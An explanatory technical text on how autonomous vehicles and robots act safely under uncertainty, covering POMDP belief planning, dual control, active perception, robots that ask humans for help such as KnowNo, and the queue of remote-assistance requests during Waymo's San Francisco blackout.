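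The wrapper stores a score from the critic. Whenever the current score exceeds the stored one by at least a set amount, the learned controller acts and the wrapper stores the new score. Otherwise, the learned controller acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the slower controller acts the rest of the time. Once the system reaches the goal, the slower controller normally takes over.

The main theorem assumes that the critic's score has an upper limit and that the slower controller reaches the goal from every starting state with at least some fixed probability, such as 99%. Under these assumptions, the combined system reaches the goal with at least the same probability. Reaching the goal here means getting ever closer to it over unlimited time.

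The proof works because the learned controller eventually stops getting turns. If the score starts at −20, can't exceed 0 and must rise by at least 0.5 to set a new record, it can set at most 40 records. If the probability of a random turn starts at 100% and shrinks by 1% at every step, the expected number of random turns is at most 100. After the last turn of either kind, the slower controller keeps running and takes the system to the goal from wherever it is.

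A short trip may end before that last turn. If the probability shrinks by only 0.1% per step, the learned controller can act in about 79% of the first 500 steps through the random rule alone. Malaniya and colleagues also bound how long the system takes and how far it strays, but these bounds need stronger assumptions.

For a vehicle, the most restrictive requirement is that the slower controller succeed from every state. A pendulum that can always swing back up meets this requirement, but a delivery vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with a person 10 m ahead does not, since no controller can undo a collision. The researchers say that the wrapper doesn't prevent violations of safety limits, so a vehicle would also need a Simplex switch or a safety filter so that it can still stop. In a crowd, that filter could again leave the vehicle waiting. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes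 that the slower controller can always act.

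## Gathering information by sensing and moving

A vehicle that stops wherever a parked van blocks its view is safe, but its view doesn't improve while it stands still. To get past, it has to find a way to see more of the crossing. The earlier calculation of the value of one look treated looking as a separate step with a fixed penalty. In practice, almost every movement changes what the sensors can detect, so a controller has to choose its movements partly for the data they will provide.

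### Planning with a belief

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a list of possible observations to an ordinary Markov decision process, with the probability of each observation given the latest action and the state it led to. The controller never receives the state itself. It keeps a belief b, a probability for every state, and updates it after taking action a and receiving observation o:

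b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, so the sum is the controller's prediction before it uses the observation. O is the probability of the observation if the new state is s′. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1. A Kalman filter uses the same prediction and correction steps, with beliefs represented as bell curves.

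Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate the belief update with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The robot recognises the third cell, its goal, but the other three look the same to it, and it is equally likely to start in any of them. Each move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. If the robot moves east twice without finding the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 33% to 74%. The moves provide this information even if the robot made them only to reach the goal. The model therefore does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information.

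### The tiger problem

In the best-known example from the same paper, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

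If q is the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10q − 100(1 − q), or 110q − 100.

| Lead in reports for the left | Belief in "left" | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

Reports for opposite sides cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other. With one action left, the agent should open a door if the expected score is better than losing 1 point by listening. This requires being more than 90% sure that it is the correct door, which takes a lead of at least two reports.

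Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for an agent with many rounds ahead is to listen until one side leads by two reports. If listening is only 65% accurate, the lead has to be five. A lead of four already makes the agent 92% sure, but it does better to listen again if it has time left.

The restart also affects how long the agent should listen. With a required lead of two, it listens 2.7 times per round on average and earns about 4.0 points. With a required lead of three, it would earn 5.2 points per round but listen 4.2 times, so it would earn less per step. An agent with only one pair of doors and unlimited time should wait for a lead of three. How much information an agent should gather therefore depends on both the danger and what else it could do with the time.

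Finding the best policy quickly becomes difficult because a plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3¹⁵ four-step plans, or more than 14 million. Street scenes have far more states and observations, so practical planners use approximations. Planning also takes time, and Budd trained separate controllers to manage that time, for example by deciding how long a robot should plan before it moves.

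### Planners that never pay to look

One popular approximation, QMDP, first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value for each action in each state. It then averages those values over the current belief. This calculation implicitly assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information now.

In the tiger problem, QMDP listens when the belief is 50%, but only because listening is the way to let a step pass with the smallest penalty. If the designers added a "wait" action with no penalty, QMDP would wait forever, because it always calculates the value of an action as if the tiger's position will be revealed in the next step.

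The Light-Dark problem is a common test for this weakness. In the version used in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), a robot on a line must stop at position 0, and there is a light at position 10. The standard deviation of the robot's position readings is roughly its distance from the light, so it is about 10 at the goal. Good planners send the robot to the light first, then to the goal. QMDP sends the robot straight to the goal but rarely has it stop there, because its position is still too uncertain.

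Planners that can value information also fail this test if they don't search far enough ahead. *MAGIC* (2020) used a two-dimensional version in which the light was far from the robot's starting position. Two established planners, DESPOT and POMCPOW, often didn't use the light because their searches included the extra moves needed to reach it but stopped before the benefit. MAGIC instead learns useful sequences of eight moves and plans with those, so it searches further ahead with the same number of decisions.

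According to course slides by Sutton and Barto, QMDP can still work surprisingly well. It should work when the system gets the data it needs just by following its route, as when a slow car gets a fuller view of a junction with every metre. It is a poor choice when the system would have to leave its route to get a useful view.

### Dual control

The unknown fact can also be about the machine itself. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this problem to a series of papers that Feldbaum began publishing in 1960. He called it dual control because a command both steers the machine and tests how it responds, two aims that can conflict.

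Suppose rain has soaked the delivery vehicle's brakes, so full braking may slow it at 2.5 to 4 m/s². With 12 m of clear road in view, the vehicle must assume the lower figure and keep to 6.6 m/s. It could test the brakes, measuring its deceleration to within 0.1 m/s². *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for such a test to be informative. Two values of an unknown quantity can both explain the same measurement if their predicted effects differ by no more than twice the measurement error, which is 0.2 m/s² here.

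At 10% of full braking, the deceleration of the weakest and strongest brakes differs by only 0.15 m/s², so the test may not distinguish them. At 50%, the difference is 0.75 m/s², and the test narrows the range for full braking to 0.4 m/s² or less. If the brakes are fine, the vehicle can then rely on at least 3.6 m/s² and drive at 7.7 m/s. But half a second at half braking slows it by up to 1 m/s and may surprise the driver behind. Driving smoothly avoids this but provides no information about the brakes.

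Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives the best compromise between probing and control for a class of linear machines with one input, assuming the worst disturbances and model parameters. The controller probes by adding a random component to its commands until it has enough data, then treats its estimate as the truth. Some probing is unavoidable because the controller cannot observe the effect of a command until it gives one.

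Exact solutions like this are rare. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) uses the established term "implicit" for controllers that approximately solve the whole dual control problem, so that probing results from optimizing the task's own objective. Explicit methods instead add a reward for information. For example, in a Light-Dark test, *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) added 30 times the information gained to the ordinary reward.

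Naveed and colleagues warn that the results can be sensitive to this weight, and that the bonus may keep rewarding exploration that no longer helps the task. It can also favour the less useful of two observations. Finding out whether an object is a bin or a postbox provides 1 bit of information if both are equally likely. Finding out whether a person is behind the van provides only 0.14 bits on average, because the initial probability is 2%. A bonus based only on information would therefore be seven times larger for identifying the object, even though the result makes no difference to the vehicle.

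An implicit method avoids this mistake in principle. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) applies one to full-size off-road vehicles with a limited field of view and demonstrates it in simulated terrain with many hidden areas. The controller reduces uncertainty only where doing so affects its performance.

### Moving to see more

At the crossing, the vehicle can improve its view by creeping forward or moving sideways. Suppose a person stands 2 m beyond the front of the van and 1 m in from the line of its side. If the vehicle's sensor passes 1 m from the van, it first detects the person when it is 4 m short of them. If it passes 2 m from the van, it detects them when it is 6 m short. With the vehicle's usual brakes, the extra metre of clearance raises the maximum speed from which it can stop in time from 4 to 5.2 m/s.

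Active perception is the use of movement to improve perception. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes earlier methods in which a car leaves its planned path to see more of a hidden area. The car needs room to do this, and steering away from a van that blocks its view may bring it closer to oncoming traffic.

Moving closer doesn't always improve a sensor's view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill, which hides the road beyond. The sensor's range shrinks steadily during the approach, then levels off. The experiment compares three variants of a planner that plans 5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.2 seconds. The simplest variant checks its path only against vehicles the car can detect and assumes they will hold their speed. The proposed variant also allows for undetected traffic,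 and its fallback is to brake fully after a delay of one planning cycle.

Suppose the crest cuts the delivery vehicle's view to 8 m, and the planning cycle adds 0.2 seconds to its half-second brake delay. If the vehicle ignored the hidden road and kept driving at 8 m/s, it would hit a stationary car at about 6.7 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to slow to 5.7 m/s before the car came into view. Moving along the road would not let it see the car from farther away.

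#### Searching on a budget

A search robot has to choose a series of viewpoints it can visit before its battery runs out, a problem called informative path planning. *Learning to Gather Information via Imitation* (2016) formalizes this limit by allowing the robot to visit another viewpoint only if its total travel cost stays within a budget B. A drone that can fly 1 km should include the trip home in that total, or it could run out of power before it gets back.

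In *Safe Data Gathering in Physical Spaces*, a thesis on unmanned aircraft, Arora (2018) calculates how much a poor planner can lose in a small search problem. A drone starts over the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, and a car is in one of the other eight cells. The drone earns 100 points for reaching the car and loses 1 for each move. It can also give up 2 points to climb high enough to find the car. It then earns an average of 98 points after subtracting the moves there and back, so climbing first yields an average of 96.

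Hindsight optimisation, a relative of QMDP, never climbs, because climbing is useless in any version of the problem where the car's location is known. It searches the cells instead and earns 34.1 points on average. The comparison favours climbing because the high view is perfect and getting it uses little of the drone's budget. If fog made the view useless half the time, the drone would still usually gain by climbing, but with a tighter budget it might not have enough left to reach the car.

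#### Probing another driver

A vehicle can also learn from how other people respond to it. Suppose the van leaves room for only one vehicle to pass, and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. The delivery vehicle starts with an estimate of 50% that the other driver is paying attention. It edges out slightly, still leaving room for the other car. Suppose also that an attentive driver slows in response 80% of the time, while an inattentive one happens to slow 10% of the time. The estimate then rises to 89% if the car slows and falls to 18% if it doesn't.

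Both kinds of driver might have behaved identically until the delivery vehicle moved, so watching for longer might not have distinguished them. Rantzer's point about commands therefore applies to people too, but a person's response is harder to interpret than a brake's. The other driver may slow for a pothole, or slow to let the vehicle through and then change their mind when it hesitates. The probe must also leave both vehicles safe if the driver never reacts, since that is one of the outcomes it is meant to detect.

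### Escape routes in known space

Arora's thesis makes exploration safe by requiring a robot to have, at every point on its path, at least one manoeuvre that stays entirely within space its sensors have found to be empty. Unknown space counts as blocked. This requirement is a form of the backup test from the previous section, and the manoeuvre can be either a stop or a turn away.

Arora prepared these manoeuvres in advance for full-size autonomous helicopters. An algorithm started with 500 candidates, each ending in a hover, and repeatedly chose the one that most increased the probability of having at least one clear escape. In an example at 25 m/s, adding more than about five manoeuvres increased this probability little. During flight, the system ran the backup test on the chosen manoeuvres.

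Turning made a large difference because the helicopter could decelerate at only 0.75 m/s². Stopping in a straight line from 60 m/s takes 2.4 km, while a turn at that speed and the maximum bank angle of 25° has a radius of about 0.8 km. According to Arora, the library allowed safe flight at up to 60 m/s, compared with 40 m/s under a rule based on stopping distance.

The system flew more than 100 km over three years. At 50 m/s that is only about half an hour of flying, so the argument for its safety depends more on the proof than on its flight record. The proof assumes that the surroundings don't move and that the helicopter knows its own position exactly, so it doesn't apply to a street with pedestrians.

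The method also handled a failed sensor. Known space stopped growing, but the helicopter's current path and escape maneuver already lay inside it. The helicopter followed the path to the end and then carried out the escape maneuver, without having to detect the fault.

#### Choosing where to look

Arora used the same escape manoeuvres to decide where to point the helicopter's lidar. Unseen space matters for safety only if an escape might pass through it, so the lidar concentrated on such space and on the landing site. Calculating the best scan exactly was too slow because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of laser beams, so Arora worked out a scanning rule in advance for a worst-case scenario.

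On one type of mission, the helicopter had to cover more than 10 km in under 210 seconds and land without hovering to inspect the site. While the lidar examined the landing site, it stopped scanning for obstacles, so the helicopter gathered less information about its escape routes. In a test flight in Virginia, the helicopter's maximum safe speed then fell as it approached the edge of known space.

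#### Actions that can't be undone

In one recorded mission, once the lidar had enough data on the landing site, it returned to scanning the space the helicopter would need to abandon the landing, which kept the decision to land reversible for as long as possible. Some ways of gathering information remove the option to back out. In the tiger problem, opening a door reveals the tiger's position with certainty, but the agent can't close it again in time. A drone that tests whether a roof will bear its weight should keep its rotors running and be ready to lift off.

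Naveed and colleagues' controller checks each exploratory manoeuvre before trying it. It pairs the manoeuvre with a backup that continues the task without exploring, and accepts the pair only if both are safe for every value the unknown quantity could still have, or safe with a chosen probability. The predicted loss in task performance from exploring must also stay within a fixed limit. Among the pairs that pass, the controller chooses the one it expects to reduce uncertainty most, with a preference for early reductions. If none passes, it follows a safe backup or its previous plan.

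They demonstrated the system on a drone with unknown air resistance and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. It would also suit the wet brakes, because testing the brakes early leaves enough road to stop even if they are weak. But it assumes that the controller observes the machine's full state perfectly and that the unknown quantity stays constant, so it doesn't cover a person hidden behind a van. The budget limits only the predicted cost, so the actual cost may be higher.

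### Repeated looks from one place

A POMDP normally treats each reading as new evidence, because its observation probabilities depend only on the current state and the latest action. This is wrong if successive readings share an error that the state leaves out. Suppose an echo makes the tiger sound as if it is behind the wrong door in 15% of rounds, and every report in such a round is wrong. A second report then adds no information, and the correct belief stays at 85%. An agent that treats the reports as independent will calculate 97% after two reports and open a door. After the penalty for listening, it will lose an average of 8.5 points per round, instead of gaining the 4.0 it would if the reports were independent.

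The same mistake is possible at the crossing. Suppose the chance of a hidden person is 6%, perhaps because a school is nearby. A slow look that finds no one lowers it to 0.33%. Driving on now has an expected loss of 3.35 units. A second look is justified if its errors are independent of the first look's, because the expected loss would fall to 1.43 units, including the loss from looking again.

But suppose that four-fifths of the look's 5% miss rate comes from the van blocking the line of sight. A second look from the same place will miss anyone the van hid from the first, so it has only a 20% chance of finding a person whom the first look missed. Even if the second look never raises a false alarm, it brings the expected total to 3.69, which is worse than driving on at once.

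Designers can include in the state whether a van is blocking the autonomous vehicle's line of sight. The belief update then gives little weight to further frames from the same position, and the planner can find that the vehicle has to move. A second sensor on the same bumper would help only if it could detect people through or underneath the van.

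## Asking a human for help

When no movement would give the delivery vehicle a better view past the van, it can still ask a person for help. For a robotaxi, this is usually a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and advises the car but does not drive it. At the crossing, the assistant would see the van from the same angle as the vehicle and could not see past it either. People are more useful when the system has the data but their meaning is unclear, as with a traffic light that has lost power or an instruction that fits two different objects.

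### KnowNo

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
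2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would be misleading, because they depend heavily on length.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which it sets by split conformal prediction.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

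Suppose the threshold is 0.20, and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and less than 0.10 to everything else. Two options score above the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl, that option might have scored 0.90 and the robot would have acted without asking.

To set the threshold, the researchers labelled the right answer in 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They made the threshold strict enough to give 99% confidence that calibrating on these 400 scenarios would meet the target failure rate. For a 15% target, their formula gives a calibration level of about 11%. For multi-step tasks, they scored each sequence by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability, so one threshold covers the whole task.

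If the person always answers correctly, the plan can be wrong only when the right option falls below the threshold. In the worst case, the metal bowl is the only option left and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Under the guarantee, that error counts the same as putting a toy in the wrong place. A 15% failure rate may be acceptable for toys, but the delivery vehicle should not drive on if the chance of a person behind the van is above 0.5%.

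#### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds up the model's probabilities from highest to lowest until the total passes a target. To compare how many questions each method needs, they tuned Simple Set to produce the right plan as often as KnowNo.

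| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for producing correct plans, 75% for sorting and 85% in the kitchen. But the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the text description includes every relevant object. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, nothing in the description indicates that the robot should ask for help.

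The help rates are high. In the sorting test, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps, and nearly every trial included a question. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often. It might also ask more often with a weaker language model, because the method maintains its success rate by relying more on human help. When GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B, replaced Google's PaLM 2, the plan was still right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

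KnowNo keeps its threshold outside the model, and research from 2026 gives this design mixed support. KnowNo never trains the model to ask, so it avoids the collapse into constant abstention that Che and colleagues found. But in Arora and colleagues' mathematics tests, training a model to fall back worked better than setting a threshold on its confidence. Both teams studied models that decline a task, not robots that wait for a person, so neither result settles how a robot should learn to ask.

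### Learning from a mentor when errors are permanent

Trial and error works for a robot that sorts toys, but not for a vehicle learning which crossings are dangerous. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that learn from a mentor, who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. They wanted to know whether such an agent can avoid disasters while asking less and less often.

#### The pessimistic agent

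*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent holds beliefs over many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them. To decide whether to ask, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case result is zero.

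Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for any event within a broad class, even if the designers never thought of it.

The proof relies on an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which the agent earns nothing. Before the event, the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart from its observations. If it is pessimistic enough, the imaginary world stays among the models it considers, so the agent sees any action that would cause the event as worthless.

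The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of belief it covers and w is the initial probability it gave the imaginary world. If w is one in a million, β must be above 99.999999% to guarantee that this chance is below 1%. The agent is as wary of harmless new events as of disasters, so the mentor has to do everything first. Nobody can compute the agent's decisions in a realistic world, and the proof gives no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

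#### How many questions are enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an approach that does not require beliefs over whole worlds. At each step, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Its score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step. The scores multiply, so small risks build up. A 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

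The agent never observes these chances. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, and only if an answer for one situation is useful in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues express this assumption as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there. If the agent in situation x takes the mentor's action from another situation x′ instead of m(x), that chance changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

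This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose situations fall evenly into 10,000 groups along a line. In each group, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other groups. The agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and gets about 450,000 situations wrong. With L = 1 and a line of length 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about one in 77,000.

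An agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and favours those that have matched the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

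Progress can be extremely slow, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). Halving the bound takes eight times as many steps when n is 1, and about two million times as many when n is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so the bound shrinks even more slowly for an agent that relies on one. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may do much better in practice.

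The 2024 result accounts only for each action's immediate risk, but a vehicle's actions also determine which situations it meets next. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible. They prove that both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions can grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

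#### A mentor who answers at once

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids causing a disaster itself, but the mentor may still cause one while acting on its behalf. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure their agent against the mentor, so their guarantee means little if the mentor is careless. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor.

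The mentor in these models also answers before the next step begins. A remote assistant might take 30 seconds, and at 8 m/s the delivery vehicle travels 240 m in that time, so it has to stop or slow down before it asks. The theorems limit how many questions one agent asks over its lifetime, but not how many a whole fleet asks in the same minute. If agents ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar, they will ask most when something unusual affects the whole city.

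### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

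The cars had little trouble at first. As the outage continued into the evening, they met more dark signals and sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager said that some cars stayed at intersections because of the delays, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo had also relied on the power company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., then parked its cars or called them back to their depots.

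City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one employee was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives himself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

#### How many cars stopped

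The published figures range from 63 to more than 1,500, mostly because they count different things. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the company's cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. There were over 1,500 stops, or about two per car on average, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Local News Matters counted each stop as a separate car when it wrote that the blackout had disabled over 1,500 vehicles, and SFCTA's summary does the same.

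According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. This matches Waymo's filing, in which over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on by itself. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* instead describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections and says most of the others pulled over and parked. That reading is unlikely because the filing records 25 times as many stops.

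| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| Just over 800 | Cars that entered the outage zone |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more that needed outside help |
| 63 | Stops that ended with a manual retrieval |

These numbers don't show how many different cars stopped or how long they blocked traffic. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had blocked the road. It had earlier refused to give the commission even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for this.

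#### A backlog or a lost connection

Waymo blames the stops on the backlog of requests, but others blame the cellular network, which the power cut also disrupted. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their home base when 5G service failed. In a LightSource article, people at robotics and driverless-car companies speculated about a similar cause. The article treated a Waymo spokesperson's reply as apparent confirmation, but it quotes the spokesperson as saying only that some cars had "sought additional context", which is equally consistent with a backlog.

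Shortly after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost all wireless contact, or they might have received advice but rejected it as unsafe. The company might also have managed its queue of requests badly. Poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

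The filing fits a backlog of requests better than a complete loss of contact. If the stopped cars needed outside help and over 96% of them later drove on, most probably got an answer eventually. Without any contact, more of them would have been left waiting for retrieval, unless the network soon recovered. The long hotline waits also suggest that staff were overloaded, and Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed those calls too.

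However, nearly all this evidence comes from Waymo. Both explanations could also be true, because a weak connection would make each request take longer and lengthen the queue. Records of when each request left a car, when it reached an assistant and when the answer arrived would separate the two causes, but Waymo has not published them. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Either explanation fits that description, since the company chose both how much its cars depended on remote staff and how many staff it had.

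#### What Waymo changed

Waymo updated its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company promised to keep a line to the city open during large events. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

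### The Fourth of July

The next large test was on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks and traffic around the Golden Gate Bridge nearly stopped. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery power while they waited and had to be towed. Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that Waymo has not said how many.

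A disabled Waymo car stopped at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, and other Waymo cars lined up behind it instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) cites a resident who watched human drivers slowly realise that the line wasn't moving and overtake the cars one by one. Smith had already seen pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the December blackout.

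Waymo's cars were only part of the problem. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called them one ingredient in a "stew of bad things", and Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed Waymo in an email to the board. None of these accounts mentions a backlog of requests like the one in December.

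The software update for power cuts could not have helped much here, because the traffic lights were not the problem. Waiting had seemed a safe default, but the cars could wait only as long as their batteries lasted. The backup for moving a stuck car may also have failed. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports in a letter to the state that the manual controls for emergency crews "did not work as designed". He asked for a working override and for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents.

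### How a queue grows

Waymo told the March hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants. According to CBS News, that is the number on duty at any one time for the entire fleet. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer about 140 a minute.

If requests arrive at random at an average of 130 a minute, the average wait is about three seconds. If they arrive at 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 1,800/140, or about 13 minutes. If new requests then fall to 100 a minute, the assistants need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

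A company could run its service for years at up to 130 requests a minute and conclude that it had plenty of staff. If requests then rose by about half, the wait would grow from seconds to minutes.

The figure of 70 assistants comes from Waymo, but the other inputs are assumptions, and they can't all be right for San Francisco. A waiting car normally has only one open request, so the roughly 800 cars in the outage zone could not have formed a queue of 1,800. Even if all of them had been waiting, 70 assistants working at that speed would have reached the last car in under six minutes. Longer waits would require slower answers or fewer free assistants. For example, if only 35 assistants were available for San Francisco and each request took two minutes, they would answer 17.5 requests a minute and take 23 minutes to clear a queue of 400 cars.

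### Rules for asking

Each request needs a time limit, after which the car stops waiting and takes its default action. Without a limit, waits in the example would keep growing, because 200 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer only 140. If requests expire after one minute, the queue levels off at about 200. The assistants still answer 140 requests a minute, and the other 60 cars take their default action.

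The limit on waiting should depend on how much the answer would help. Suppose a street camera gave the assistant a perfect view behind the van at the crossing, and every ten seconds of waiting added 1 unit of loss for the delivery vehicle. Asking would have an expected loss of 0.1 plus the loss from waiting, compared with 2.34 for a slow look, so asking is better only if the answer arrives within about 22 seconds. A vehicle that knows the current waiting time can therefore decide not to ask when the wait would be longer than that.

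Where the car waits also matters. A car that asks for help before it enters an intersection can pull over first if it has a clear view of the kerb, but one that asks halfway across blocks traffic until the answer comes. Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the system. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3 on the SAE scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4. He also wants a minimum standard for the mitigated risk condition, the state that a vehicle must reach after a fallback, so that stopping in live traffic doesn't automatically qualify.

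Cars that block a road should go to the front of the queue. Suppose 10 of the 200 requests a minute come from cars in the way of an ambulance or blocking a junction. With 70 people at work, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so the urgent cars get attention almost immediately. That leaves 130 answers a minute for the other requests, so working through a queue of 1,800 takes 14 minutes instead of 13. But urgency can't be the only criterion, because in a line of stuck robotaxis, answering the fifth car is useless until the car at the front has moved.

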